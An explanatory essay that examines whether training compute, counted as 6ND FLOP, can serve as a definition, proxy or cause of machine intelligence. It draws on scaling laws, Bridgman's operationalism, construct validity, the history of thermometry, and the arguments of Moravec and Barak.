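# Defining machine intelligence by training compute: the argument, its limits and its effect on research

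## Training compute, capability and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some researchers treat that number as a measure of the model's intelligence. The measure is attractive because anyone who knows the model's size and the amount of text used to train it can work out the number without testing the model. But this is a strange use of the word "intelligence", which ordinarily means the ability to learn, reason and solve new problems. Whether it is defensible depends largely on how compute affects a model's abilities.

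### From random numbers to a finished model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are units of text, mostly words and fragments of words. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are typically billions of adjustable numbers.

Training starts with pre-training, which *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes step by step. The developers set the model's parameters to random values, so its first predictions are worthless. They feed in a sequence from a very large collection of text, and the model assigns a probability to each token based on the tokens before it. The training program uses those probabilities to compute the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model predicted the sequence. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how each parameter affected the loss,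 and the program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real text more probable. The program repeats this process with the next sequence. Nobody has to mark the predictions by hand, because the program can check each one against the token that actually appears in the text.

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, which is not the same as answering questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape how the model answers and acts. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning at the AI company Anthropic as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. The textbook writer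 Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, distinguishes the two stages more sharply, saying that pre-training gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model use it.

After training, each answer the model produces takes further computation, called inference compute. Training does not fix the amount, because the same model can answer immediately or write out a long chain of reasoning first.

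When researchers relate compute to model quality, they nearly always mean pre-training compute, written C. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study of how regulators use such numbers, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend leaving post-training out of the count, partly because it made little difference. Fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent of the pre-training compute, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. These figures may not hold for a 2026 model because, by Raschka's account, most of the field's attention has since gone to reinforcement learning. A recital of the European Union's AI Act instead adds up the compute used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

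### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A count of FLOP is a total, while a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

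Hardly anyone tallies the operations one by one. The usual shortcut is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model sees in training. The 6 comes from a short argument in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan, the first author, is the Kaplan who now writes for Anthropic). To process one token, the computer uses each parameter about once. It multiplies some number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter and 2N in all. That is the forward pass. Backpropagation, the backward pass, costs about twice as much, or 4N, because at each layer of the network the computer has to work out how the loss depends on that layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can carry the calculation on to the layer before. Together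 that is 6N for every token of training text, and D tokens give 6ND. A model in use needs only the forward pass, so inference costs roughly 2N per token.

Take an invented model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text:

C = 6 × (10 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That would take somewhat over 600 A100s a week at full speed, which no real training run sustains. The model is small by current standards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less. He added that people tend to overestimate the figure.

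The rule is a serviceable approximation. It omits the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which Kaplan and colleagues warned would matter for very long passages. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N has to be the number of parameters used for each token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the rule with a fuller count for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's estimate. The gap is wider for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that the AI company DeepMind trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP and the fuller count gives 6.3 × 10^23. An error of that size matters little when comparing models whose training compute differs by factors of a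 thousand or a million.

### Loss, perplexity and benchmark scores

Compute is an input to training. Researchers measure the results with two quite different kinds of number, and much of the confusion over "intelligence" starts when someone switches from one to the other.

The first number, the loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 4, which is the value the model would get if it gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/4. Lower is better for both, and they always rank models in the same order, which is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats them as interchangeable.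 Greene uses base-2 logarithms, which give the number of bits needed to store each token with the model's help. The three tokens would take 1, 2 and 3 bits, so a model that predicts text well also compresses it well.

A loss value can be interpreted only if one knows which text it was measured on and how the developers cut that text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a change of vocabulary rescales every value. The choice of text matters at least as much. Hoffmann and colleagues measured their model, Chinchilla, in bits per byte, a unit that removes the effect of tokenization, and got 0.337 on computer code from GitHub and 1.111 on a collection of mathematics problems. When OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models in November 2026, it used one fixed set of code from its own codebase, which the models had not seen in training, so the figures can show a trend. *Interpreting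 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies two obvious problems with the measure, which are that nobody can compare these values with another company's and that it covers only pre-training.

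A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the share the model gets right. MMLU, for instance, consists of exam-like multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Guessing yields 25 percent, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, and human experts score an estimated 89.8 percent. Such scores are the evidence for a model's capability, meaning what it can do on given tasks under stated conditions. Changing the conditions can change the score substantially. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6 percent with no worked examples before the question, 58.5 percent with five and 66.7 percent with ten, although its loss and training compute were the same throughout.

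### What a scaling law relates

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers spend more. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave language models the best-known early version. They trained a large number of models, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. When they gave each budget to a model of the right size, the loss followed a power law in compute:

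L = (k / C)^0.05

where k is a constant that depends on the tokenization. The exponent is small, and small exponents mean slow returns. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by a little over 3 percent, and multiplying it by ten lowers it by 11. To halve the loss, the formula would demand about a million times the compute. What impressed people was how regular the curve was, over something like eight orders of magnitude. It cannot go on for ever, as Kaplan and colleagues said themselves, because text is never fully predictable and the loss must level off somewhere above zero.

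Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, built that floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

In the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, 1.69 estimates the unpredictability of text itself, which no model could get below. The term with N is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. For a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00. Ten times the compute, spread evenly over parameters and tokens, lowers the predicted loss to 1.91. Hoffmann and colleagues also disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens.

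The same formula shows that C alone does not determine the loss. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens also takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but its predicted loss is 2.05. Although the difference in loss is small, a developer who divided the budget well could reach 2.05 with about 40 percent of the compute. These figures come from a fitted formula, applied partly outside the range of the runs behind it, so they illustrate its shape and are not forecasts. People who say that loss is a function of compute are assuming that the developer divides the budget well. Real developers often have reasons not to, such as the lower cost of running a smaller model trained on more text.

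Predictions from a scaling law also assume a fixed network design, type of data and training procedure, and changing these moves the curve. Kaplan and colleagues trained an older type of network, the LSTM, on the same data as their Transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models), and it fell behind on tokens late in a passage, where there is more context to use. Training programs also shrink the size of the parameter adjustments on a schedule, and Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly worse results when the schedule ran more than 25 percent past the actual end of training. Slopes differ between experimental regimes too, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, classes the scaling law as a local empirical model. Researchers also have no agreed theory from which to predict when the trend will break. Kaplan and colleagues called their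 own results mysterious in 2020, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear.

The scaling law relates compute to loss and contains no term for abilities such as doing arithmetic, writing a working program or giving sound advice. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that often share a name. The weak claim is that loss falls as a power of compute, which an experiment could refute. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can test the strong claim as it stands, because its proponents do not specify which abilities will appear, or when. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) left it to later work to determine whether a lower loss brings better results on language tasks.

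A language model's loss broadly tracks its performance in practice. Raschka finds it fascinating how well it does so, since the metric only concerns the next token. There are exceptions for particular abilities. Chinchilla, trained with about the same compute as Gopher, predicted text better on every part of a large and varied test collection, but it did worse in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. The toxicity of the two models' output hardly differed. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with published parameters, capability at a given perplexity has been rising about half as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Post-training is the most likely reason.

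Pachocki writes of the "intelligence" that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text, and proposes to track it by the loss, which measures something the model does. Training compute, C, is one step further removed because it measures the computation developers used to produce the model. A researcher could call one model more intelligent than another and mean only that its 6ND is larger. This number is exact enough, doesn't depend on any test, and predicts the loss well under a fixed recipe and a sensible budget. Those properties leave open whether the researcher should call it the model's intelligence.

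## Circular definitions and how a measure of inputs avoids them

A researcher who calls 6ND a model's intelligence is giving the word an operational definition, which fixes a term's meaning by the procedure for measuring it. The best-known defender of such definitions was Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He had a practical reason to care about them, because every known gauge broke down at the pressures he produced, which were nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before. He had to establish new measures before he could say what pressure he had reached. *Operationalism* (2009), the philosopher Hasok Chang's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts this history and quotes the most drastic form of Bridgman's view, that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

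Bridgman's main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler, but the distance to the moon by timing light over a round trip. Bridgman held that these are two concepts and that, strictly, each needs its own name. He accepted a single name as long as the two procedures give the same numbers wherever both can be used, but he considered this a convenience and did not think it proved that they measure the same thing. By this standard, training compute and a benchmark score are two concepts, and a researcher who calls both "intelligence" has to show that they agree.

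### Intelligence as what the tests test

Psychology had a famous operational definition of intelligence four years before Bridgman's book came out. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring defined measurable intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He meant this as a narrow starting point for research. People who did well on one test tended to do well on others, and he attributed this to a "common factor", which he compared to power in physics. Each test also drew on some special ability, such as arithmetic, which he did not count as intelligence.

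Boring wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence", whose ordinary meaning is much broader. He had seen the confusion it caused when army psychologists reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, and the public became alarmed about the nation's minds. Boring answered that the figure applied only to what the tests tested. That capacity stops growing in adolescence, much as height stops a few years later, while skill and knowledge presumably go on accumulating. Some competent army surgeons had scored low. A year earlier, in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) had warned that people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers.

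Boring's definition uses what people do on a test, but an operational definition can also use what the experimenter does to the subject beforehand. The psychologist Edward Tolman, for example, measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something he could control. Training compute is the same kind of measure, because it depends on what developers did to the model and not on what the model did afterwards.

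### Objections, and the idea of construct validity

By the middle of the twentieth century, most philosophers had turned against operationalism as a theory of meaning. One complaint, which Donald Gillies pressed, is that it makes every measuring procedure correct by definition. If intelligence is whatever the test measures, the test cannot be a bad test of intelligence. Likewise, if intelligence is 6ND, a model's FLOP count cannot be a wrong measure of its intelligence. Scientists do not talk this way about their instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports the realists' version of the complaint, which is that researchers try to reduce measurement error, and this makes little sense unless there is something for the measurement to be wrong about.

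Carl Hempel worried that if each procedure defines its own concept, every new instrument adds another, and scientists lose the simple, connected account of the world they seek. Under the same rule, each AI benchmark would define its own kind of intelligence. Other critics pointed to useful concepts in physics that no measuring operation defines directly, such as the wavefunction in quantum mechanics, and Bridgman accepted the example.

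These objections refute Bridgman's slogan, but they are much weaker against operational definitions used as a working tool. According to the philosopher Uljana Feest, psychologists came to use such definitions provisionally, to state what they would treat as signs of the thing they were studying. Researchers can reasonably use compute in this way, but a provisional definition can turn out to be poor, so they need a way to check it.

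Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. The classic paper on it is Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). To assess it, a researcher works out how different measurements should relate to one another, given the concept, and then checks whether they do. For example, if two tests both measure intelligence, they should rank people in roughly the same order.

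*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) in effect applies this kind of check to AI benchmarks. It compares language models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as a test of machine intelligence, with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that scored higher on ARC-AGI did not reliably rank higher on LMArena. High puzzle scores also did not carry over to ordinary tasks such as extracting names and other items from a text. This second result seems more damaging, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, so the mismatch with LMArena could be as much the fault of the votes as of the puzzles. The paper concludes that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence and instead measure how broadly and reliably a model performs.

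### How the circle arises

A measure lacks construct validity if it doesn't measure the concept it is named after. Circularity is a separate fault, which a measure can have even if everyone agrees that its name fits.

Suppose a researcher gives two models the same questions and defines the more intelligent model as the one that makes fewer errors. The statement "more intelligent models make fewer errors" is then true by definition. No experiment could disprove it, so we learn nothing about the models from it.

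Hardly anyone would publish that sentence. The trouble is harder to spot when a researcher relates intelligence to some other quantity that comes from the same errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, supply a good example of such a quantity. They ask a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency:

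error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The denominator of this fraction is the model's total error. If high intelligence is also defined as low total error, the same number helps determine both quantities the researcher wants to compare.

Suppose two identical models each have a bias² of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, so each has an error-incoherence of 50 percent. Because an experiment has a limited number of attempts, its estimates will be slightly off. Suppose it estimates a bias² of 0.16 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, while both variance estimates stay at 0.20. The total errors are then 0.36 and 0.44, so the first model counts as more intelligent. Its error-incoherence is 56 percent, against 45 percent for the second. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the more intelligent model is less coherent, when the two models are identical.

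If the same bad luck had affected the estimates of variance instead, the result would have been reversed, with 44 percent for the apparently more intelligent model and 55 percent for the other. Testing more models does not remove the problem. If the estimates of bias are noisier than those of variance, chance errors push measured intelligence and measured incoherence in the same direction, which produces a trend across the models.

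Better data would reduce the noise, but a second link would remain. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so among models with equal variance, the one with the lower total error must have the higher error-incoherence. But a model whose variance falls faster than its bias becomes more coherent as its errors decline, and Hägele and colleagues point out that their ratio allows comparisons between models with different error rates. A finding that relates error-incoherence to total error can therefore still reflect real differences between the models, but it is hard to separate those from the effect of dividing by total error.

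According to the LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, an experiment cannot support conclusions about the models if we would expect the same results under a plausible hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models. This rule applies here because shared arithmetic is such a hypothesis.

### The case for compute, premise by premise

Counting a model's inputs looks like a clean way out. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

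1. A claim that some behavior B changes with intelligence is testable only if researchers measure intelligence independently of B.
2. Measures of intelligence that use performance often share data or error rates with B.
3. Developers fix a model's training compute before anyone tests the model.
4. So if training compute is the measure of intelligence, the claim that B changes with intelligence is testable.

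This is a reconstruction, and the researchers who proposed compute as the measure may not have reasoned in these steps. In practice the justification can be very short. For example, Hägele and colleagues order one family of models by size, call size "an imperfect proxy for intelligence", and proceed to the experiment.

#### Does a test need an independent measure?

Bridgman gave the diameter of the electron as an example of a vicious circle. Physicists put the diameter at 10^-13 centimeters, a figure they had obtained by solving the equations of electrodynamics. To find out whether those equations hold at so small a scale, they would have to measure lengths at that scale, but they could only get such lengths from the equations themselves.

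Other cases of this kind of circularity are harmless. A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands when it gets hotter, but experimenters can still use one to test whether things expand with heat if they first check it against a thermometer that works on a different principle, such as a gas thermometer that keeps the volume of the gas constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this example from Allan Franklin and colleagues, who conclude that the circularity is not vicious.

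That solution assumes that somebody already has a trustworthy thermometer. Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* is about how people came to have one. To infer temperature from the volume of a liquid, we need the law that connects the two, but to find that law we need to know the temperatures. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave very different readings between the freezing and boiling points of water, even though they all read 0 at the first and 100 at the second. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26, according to Chang's figures in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book.

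In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing hot and cold water and comparing thermometer readings with calculated temperatures. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, for example, should reach 50 degrees. Of the thermometer liquids he tried, mercury came closest to the calculated values. But De Luc assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, which John Dalton rejected.

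Henri Victor Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, got further by assuming less. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities passed, staying within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Regnault's air thermometer contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. This did not undermine the test, because the tubes held little air and because he was testing whether the final readings agreed, regardless of how he had obtained them.

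Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists use a measure they have reason to doubt to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. NYU's notes repeat his comparison to a pair of scratched glasses through which he can still see the scratches. Many philosophers have concluded from such loops that the measurements do not report facts independent of our interests. But Alistair Isaac, in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, argues that successful measurement still gives us limited but true knowledge of stable "fixed points".

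Whoever is right about that, the history counts against the first premise as it stands. A test does not have to be completely independent, but it must be possible to fail, and mercury failed Regnault's test. In principle, AI researchers could refine performance measures the same way, for instance by requiring that two sets of questions written to the same specification rank models in the same order. But thermometry took 75 years to get from De Luc's mixtures to Regnault's tables, and it is hard to name a benchmark with the standing of the air thermometer. Until there is one, a researcher with an independent measure is in a much better position than one without.

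#### Do performance measures have to share data with the behavior?

Studies often measure intelligence and B on the same questions, but they don't have to. The simplest remedy is a held-out test, which measures intelligence on one set of questions and B on another. In the example of the two identical models, a lucky error estimate on the first set would then not affect error-incoherence on the second, and the false difference would disappear on average. The two sets may still share a subject, so a model that has learned the subject does well on both, but that would result from what the model has learned rather than from dividing by the same number.

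Hägele and colleagues used a similar separation in a survey. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. The entities the first group judged more intelligent were the ones the second group judged less coherent. No rating was used in both rankings, which removes the arithmetical circularity. The two groups could still share a popular belief that clever people are scatterbrained, in which case the survey measured that belief.

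Held-out tests are harder to arrange when the measure of intelligence is broader. Dhar and colleagues want to replace intelligence with a model's expected performance over an environment of tasks. If that environment includes nearly everything people ask of a model, few behaviors are left to serve as B. An index that combines many benchmarks has the same problem. So the second premise describes a common practice that careful researchers can avoid with some extra work. If they use training compute instead, they don't need to reserve any questions for measuring intelligence.

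#### Is compute really settled before the test?

For pre-training compute the answer is yes, since no later answer by the model can change 6ND.

A measure of intelligence that counted inference compute as well as training compute would partly record the behavior it was supposed to explain. How long a model reasons about a question depends partly on the question and on the model, and Hägele and colleagues found that errors were less consistent where models reasoned longer. Effective compute, which adjusts the count for better methods, can also depend on performance, because researchers have to estimate the adjustment from how well models do.

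A less obvious problem is that the sample of models can be biased even when the measure is independent. Suppose a company drops any large model that behaves erratically in internal tests and releases the rest. Outside researchers will find that large models are steady because they never see the erratic ones, even though every FLOP count is correct and was settled in advance.

### What earns compute the name

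With these repairs, the argument shows that a claim about training compute and B is testable, but it gives no reason to call training compute intelligence.

Many properties of a model are fixed before anyone tests it, including the number of letters in its name. That number has nothing to do with the model's errors, so "Models with longer names are less coherent" is testable and not circular, but nobody would take it for a claim about intelligence.

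Unlike the length of a model's name, training compute predicts how well the model performs. Scaling laws relate compute to loss, and results on many benchmarks also improve with compute, though less regularly. If performance had not improved with compute, it is hard to see why anyone would have proposed compute as a measure of intelligence. The reason for calling it one therefore depends on test results, even though the measure was supposed to free researchers from tests.

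Under a stricter account of validity, training compute would not count as a measure of intelligence at all. According to the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer can qualify because heat makes the mercury rise. Compute does not, because a model's intelligence does not cause its FLOP count. If there is a causal link, it runs from compute to intelligence, as it does from fuel to heat in a furnace.

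Fuel can still be useful evidence about temperature. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and converted the results to degrees Fahrenheit, which gave 21,877 degrees for one furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell later objected that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, and that the extra fuel needed to melt it was far too little to justify the enormous gap between the two on Wedgwood's scale. He could therefore tell that something was wrong with the clay measurements without having a better thermometer. Training compute can provide a similar check on benchmarks. If a small training run produces a spectacular score, the test is the first thing to suspect.

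An older case from psychology is a closer parallel. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed to measure the strength of a sensation, which nobody can observe from outside, by the observable strength of the stimulus. He had people compare pairs of stimuli, such as two sounds, and recorded the smallest differences they could notice. If each of those differences is an equal step in sensation, then sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. An experimenter can use that law to work out how loud a sound seems from its physical intensity, without asking the listener. But deriving the law required asking listeners and assuming that the steps are equal. Psychologists and physicists argued for most of a century about whether anyone could measure sensation.

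A researcher can count the FLOP used to train a model without looking at any of its answers, but has to point to those answers to justify treating the count as a measure of intelligence. Fechner's method likewise measured independently but depended on what it was measuring for its justification. The philosopher Mariam Thalos draws a related distinction between certifying that a quantity is measurable on some scale and settling other questions of evidence, and argues that the certifying comes first. As a measure of computation, FLOP easily meet that requirement. They have a true zero and meaningful ratios, so one training run can take exactly ten times as much computation as another. It does not follow that the resulting model is ten times as intelligent, any more than 60 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 30.

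A measure can be justified by the effects of what it measures, as every thermometer is, but this becomes a problem when the same evidence supports both the name and the finding. Suppose a researcher calls compute "intelligence" because models with more of it make fewer mistakes on a certain exam, and then reports that intelligence changes the pattern of mistakes on that exam. The relation between compute and the pattern is a real finding, which could have turned out otherwise. But the only evidence in the report for calling compute "intelligence" is the number of mistakes on the same exam, so the claim about intelligence is circular even though compute can be measured without the exam.

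## Compute as definition, as proxy and as cause

People who link training compute to intelligence may mean that "intelligence", applied to a machine, refers to compute. They may instead mean that compute is a usable proxy for intelligence, or that compute produces it. Many of them switch between these claims without noticing, but evidence that would refute one claim can have no bearing on the others.

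### What could count against each claim

A model trained on random strings of letters with 10^26 FLOP would be useless. If intelligence means training compute, it would also be one of the most intelligent models in existence. Anyone committed to the definition could accept this, because evidence can't show that a definition is false. Critics can still argue that it is misleading or pointless.

Using compute as a proxy for capability is riskier than using it as a definition, because evidence can count against it. A researcher who does so claims that, within some group of models, those with more training compute are usually more capable. This would be wrong for a group in which ranking the models by compute and by capability often gave different results. Proposals for international agreements to monitor large computing clusters rely on a proxy of this kind. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post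 on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) raised a problem for these proposals. Anthropic's figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models included post-training. If frontier models need so little compute, developers outside the monitored clusters might soon be able to build dangerous ones. Compute would then be a poor proxy for danger, even if more of it still improved every model.

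To test whether compute causes intelligence, researchers have to change the compute and hold the rest of the recipe fixed. Scaling-law experiments do this for loss. They would have refuted the claim that compute lowers loss if the curve had gone flat, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that many skeptics expect it to flatten soon. To test the causal claim for abilities, proponents would have to name the abilities in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin warn that the choice of metric can create a sudden jump in measured ability. In one study they cite, GPT models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly when the researchers marked answers right or wrong, but the jump disappeared when the researchers measured how far off each answer was.

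Compute can be a useful proxy for capability without being a cause of it. Companies with the most compute may also have the best data and the most experienced engineers, in which case compute would track capability even if it contributed little. Compute can also be a bad proxy even if it does increase capability. If two developers use very different methods, the one with less compute may well produce the better model.

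### Moravec and raw power

The causal claim is much older than language models. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that AI was making disappointing progress because computers were about a million times too slow. He based this on human vision, which he estimated performs 10,000 simple operations a second on an image of a million pixels. The PDP-10, a standard laboratory computer of the time, would have needed 160 seconds for one such operation. He compared AI researchers to early aircraft designers, who had struggled with weak engines, and concluded that "with enough power anything will fly" and that clever design could come later, after some experience with bad airplanes.

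The power Moravec meant was a machine's running speed, in operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, before the finished model does anything. The two arguments have the same form, but a figure from one can't be used in the other.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply from the same month, survives among the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. It says that the ideas of the day were not guaranteed to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. It concedes that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase in power.

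The reply also argues that if speed is all that is missing, a slow computer should succeed given enough time. By Moravec's estimates, a PDP-10 could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time. He should therefore have been able to demonstrate brute-force vision already. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known, which the reply calls "simply false".

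Both men were partly right, because researchers in 1976 lacked both the computing power and the ideas that would make use of it. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, researchers had the fundamental methods of deep learning in the 1980s, but these became effective only in the 2010s, with larger datasets and faster chips. Moravec (1998) later observed, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. This is what one would expect if hardware drives progress, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment, because researchers were also improving their methods over the same years.

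### Barak's local unit

All three claims appear in *The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs* (2023), a short essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak starts with dollars as a measure of wealth. They are imperfect because they leave out future earnings and social connections, and because a dollar buys different amounts in different countries and periods. But they work well enough within one place and time, where a person with more dollars is wealthier, other things being roughly equal.

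Barak wants a unit of intelligence that is "local" in the same sense. He isn't looking for a scale that would rank humans, elephants and GPT-4, and he doubts that a single one could, because elephants have impressive memories although humans do better at most other things. For animals he proposes the neuron. In the genus *Homo*, he argues, species with larger brains have by and large been the smarter ones. (He needs the restriction to one genus. The largest brains in the world, as Moravec had noted, belong to sperm whales.)

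For language models, Barak's unit of intelligence is the FLOP. He claims that as long as developers keep to the Transformer design and follow best practice in scaling up compute and data, the model trained with more compute is the more intelligent one. He calls this measurement imperfect, but probably better than giving models IQ exams designed for humans.

Barak admits that this may look like a tautology so far, but he draws a consequence from it. Developers build a chatbot in two phases, pre-training and fine-tuning. By his count, pre-training takes a trillion or more gradient steps (small adjustments to the parameters), while fine-tuning takes fewer than a million. Pre-training therefore uses over 99.9 percent of the training compute, and perhaps as much as 99.9999 percent. Barak concludes that the pre-trained model "captures more than 99.9% of the intelligence". He grants that fine-tuning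 can make a model far more useful, and notes that small, well-tuned models compete reasonably well with models that had roughly 100 times their training compute. But he treats this as a difference in usefulness rather than intelligence.

He compares the pre-trained model to a forklift, which supplies strength but needs a driver. In his view, the model has no goals of its own, and the small amount of training added afterwards gives it direction. The part of an AI system that developers need to align with human wishes therefore differs from the part that accounts for its intelligence. He considers this hopeful, because the part to be aligned can be much smaller.

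It is unclear whether Barak treats compute as a definition of intelligence, a proxy for it or a cause of it. A "unit of intelligence" sounds like a definition, but a definition can't be an imperfect measurement of the thing it defines. His statement that a model's intelligence ultimately derives from the FLOP invested in it is a causal claim. The most charitable reading is that he proposes compute as a proxy for intelligence within one family of models. One reader objected that scaling up the compute of a hashmap, a lookup table, won't produce intelligence. That is true, but Barak had already excluded such cases by limiting his claim to current architectures.

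His condition about best practice is more of a problem. If a model trained with a great deal of compute performs badly, a defender of the proxy can always reply that its developers did something wrong. To test the proxy, someone has to define good practice beforehand, for example by specifying the ratio of training text to parameters.

Going from 99.9 percent of the compute to 99.9 percent of the intelligence is trivial if intelligence means compute. If compute is only a proxy, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a proxy that ranks whole models correctly may not measure how much each stage of training contributed. The percentage also needs a scale with a true zero. Compute has one, but no test of capability does, so it is hard to see what "99.9 percent of the intelligence" could mean except 99.9 percent of the FLOP.

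### What reinforcement learning did to the 99.9 percent

Fine-tuning used little compute in 2023 partly because, as Barak explained, it required specially collected data that people often had to label. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers eases that limit, because the model produces its own attempts and a program can grade them. Barak had anticipated something like this when he pointed out that Go and chess programs had improved by playing against themselves, though he said he didn't know what the equivalent for language would be.

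*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a method for counting the operations. The model writes several attempts at each problem. Each token it writes takes one forward pass, or 2N operations, where N is again the number of parameters in use. A reference copy of the model then processes the same text, which takes another 2N per token. Training on the attempts takes the usual 6N, which brings the total to 10N per token.

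Pre-training a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Barak's remaining 0.1 percent would be enough for about 1.2 billion tokens of attempts. For reinforcement learning to use as much compute as pre-training, the model would have to generate about 1.2 trillion tokens.

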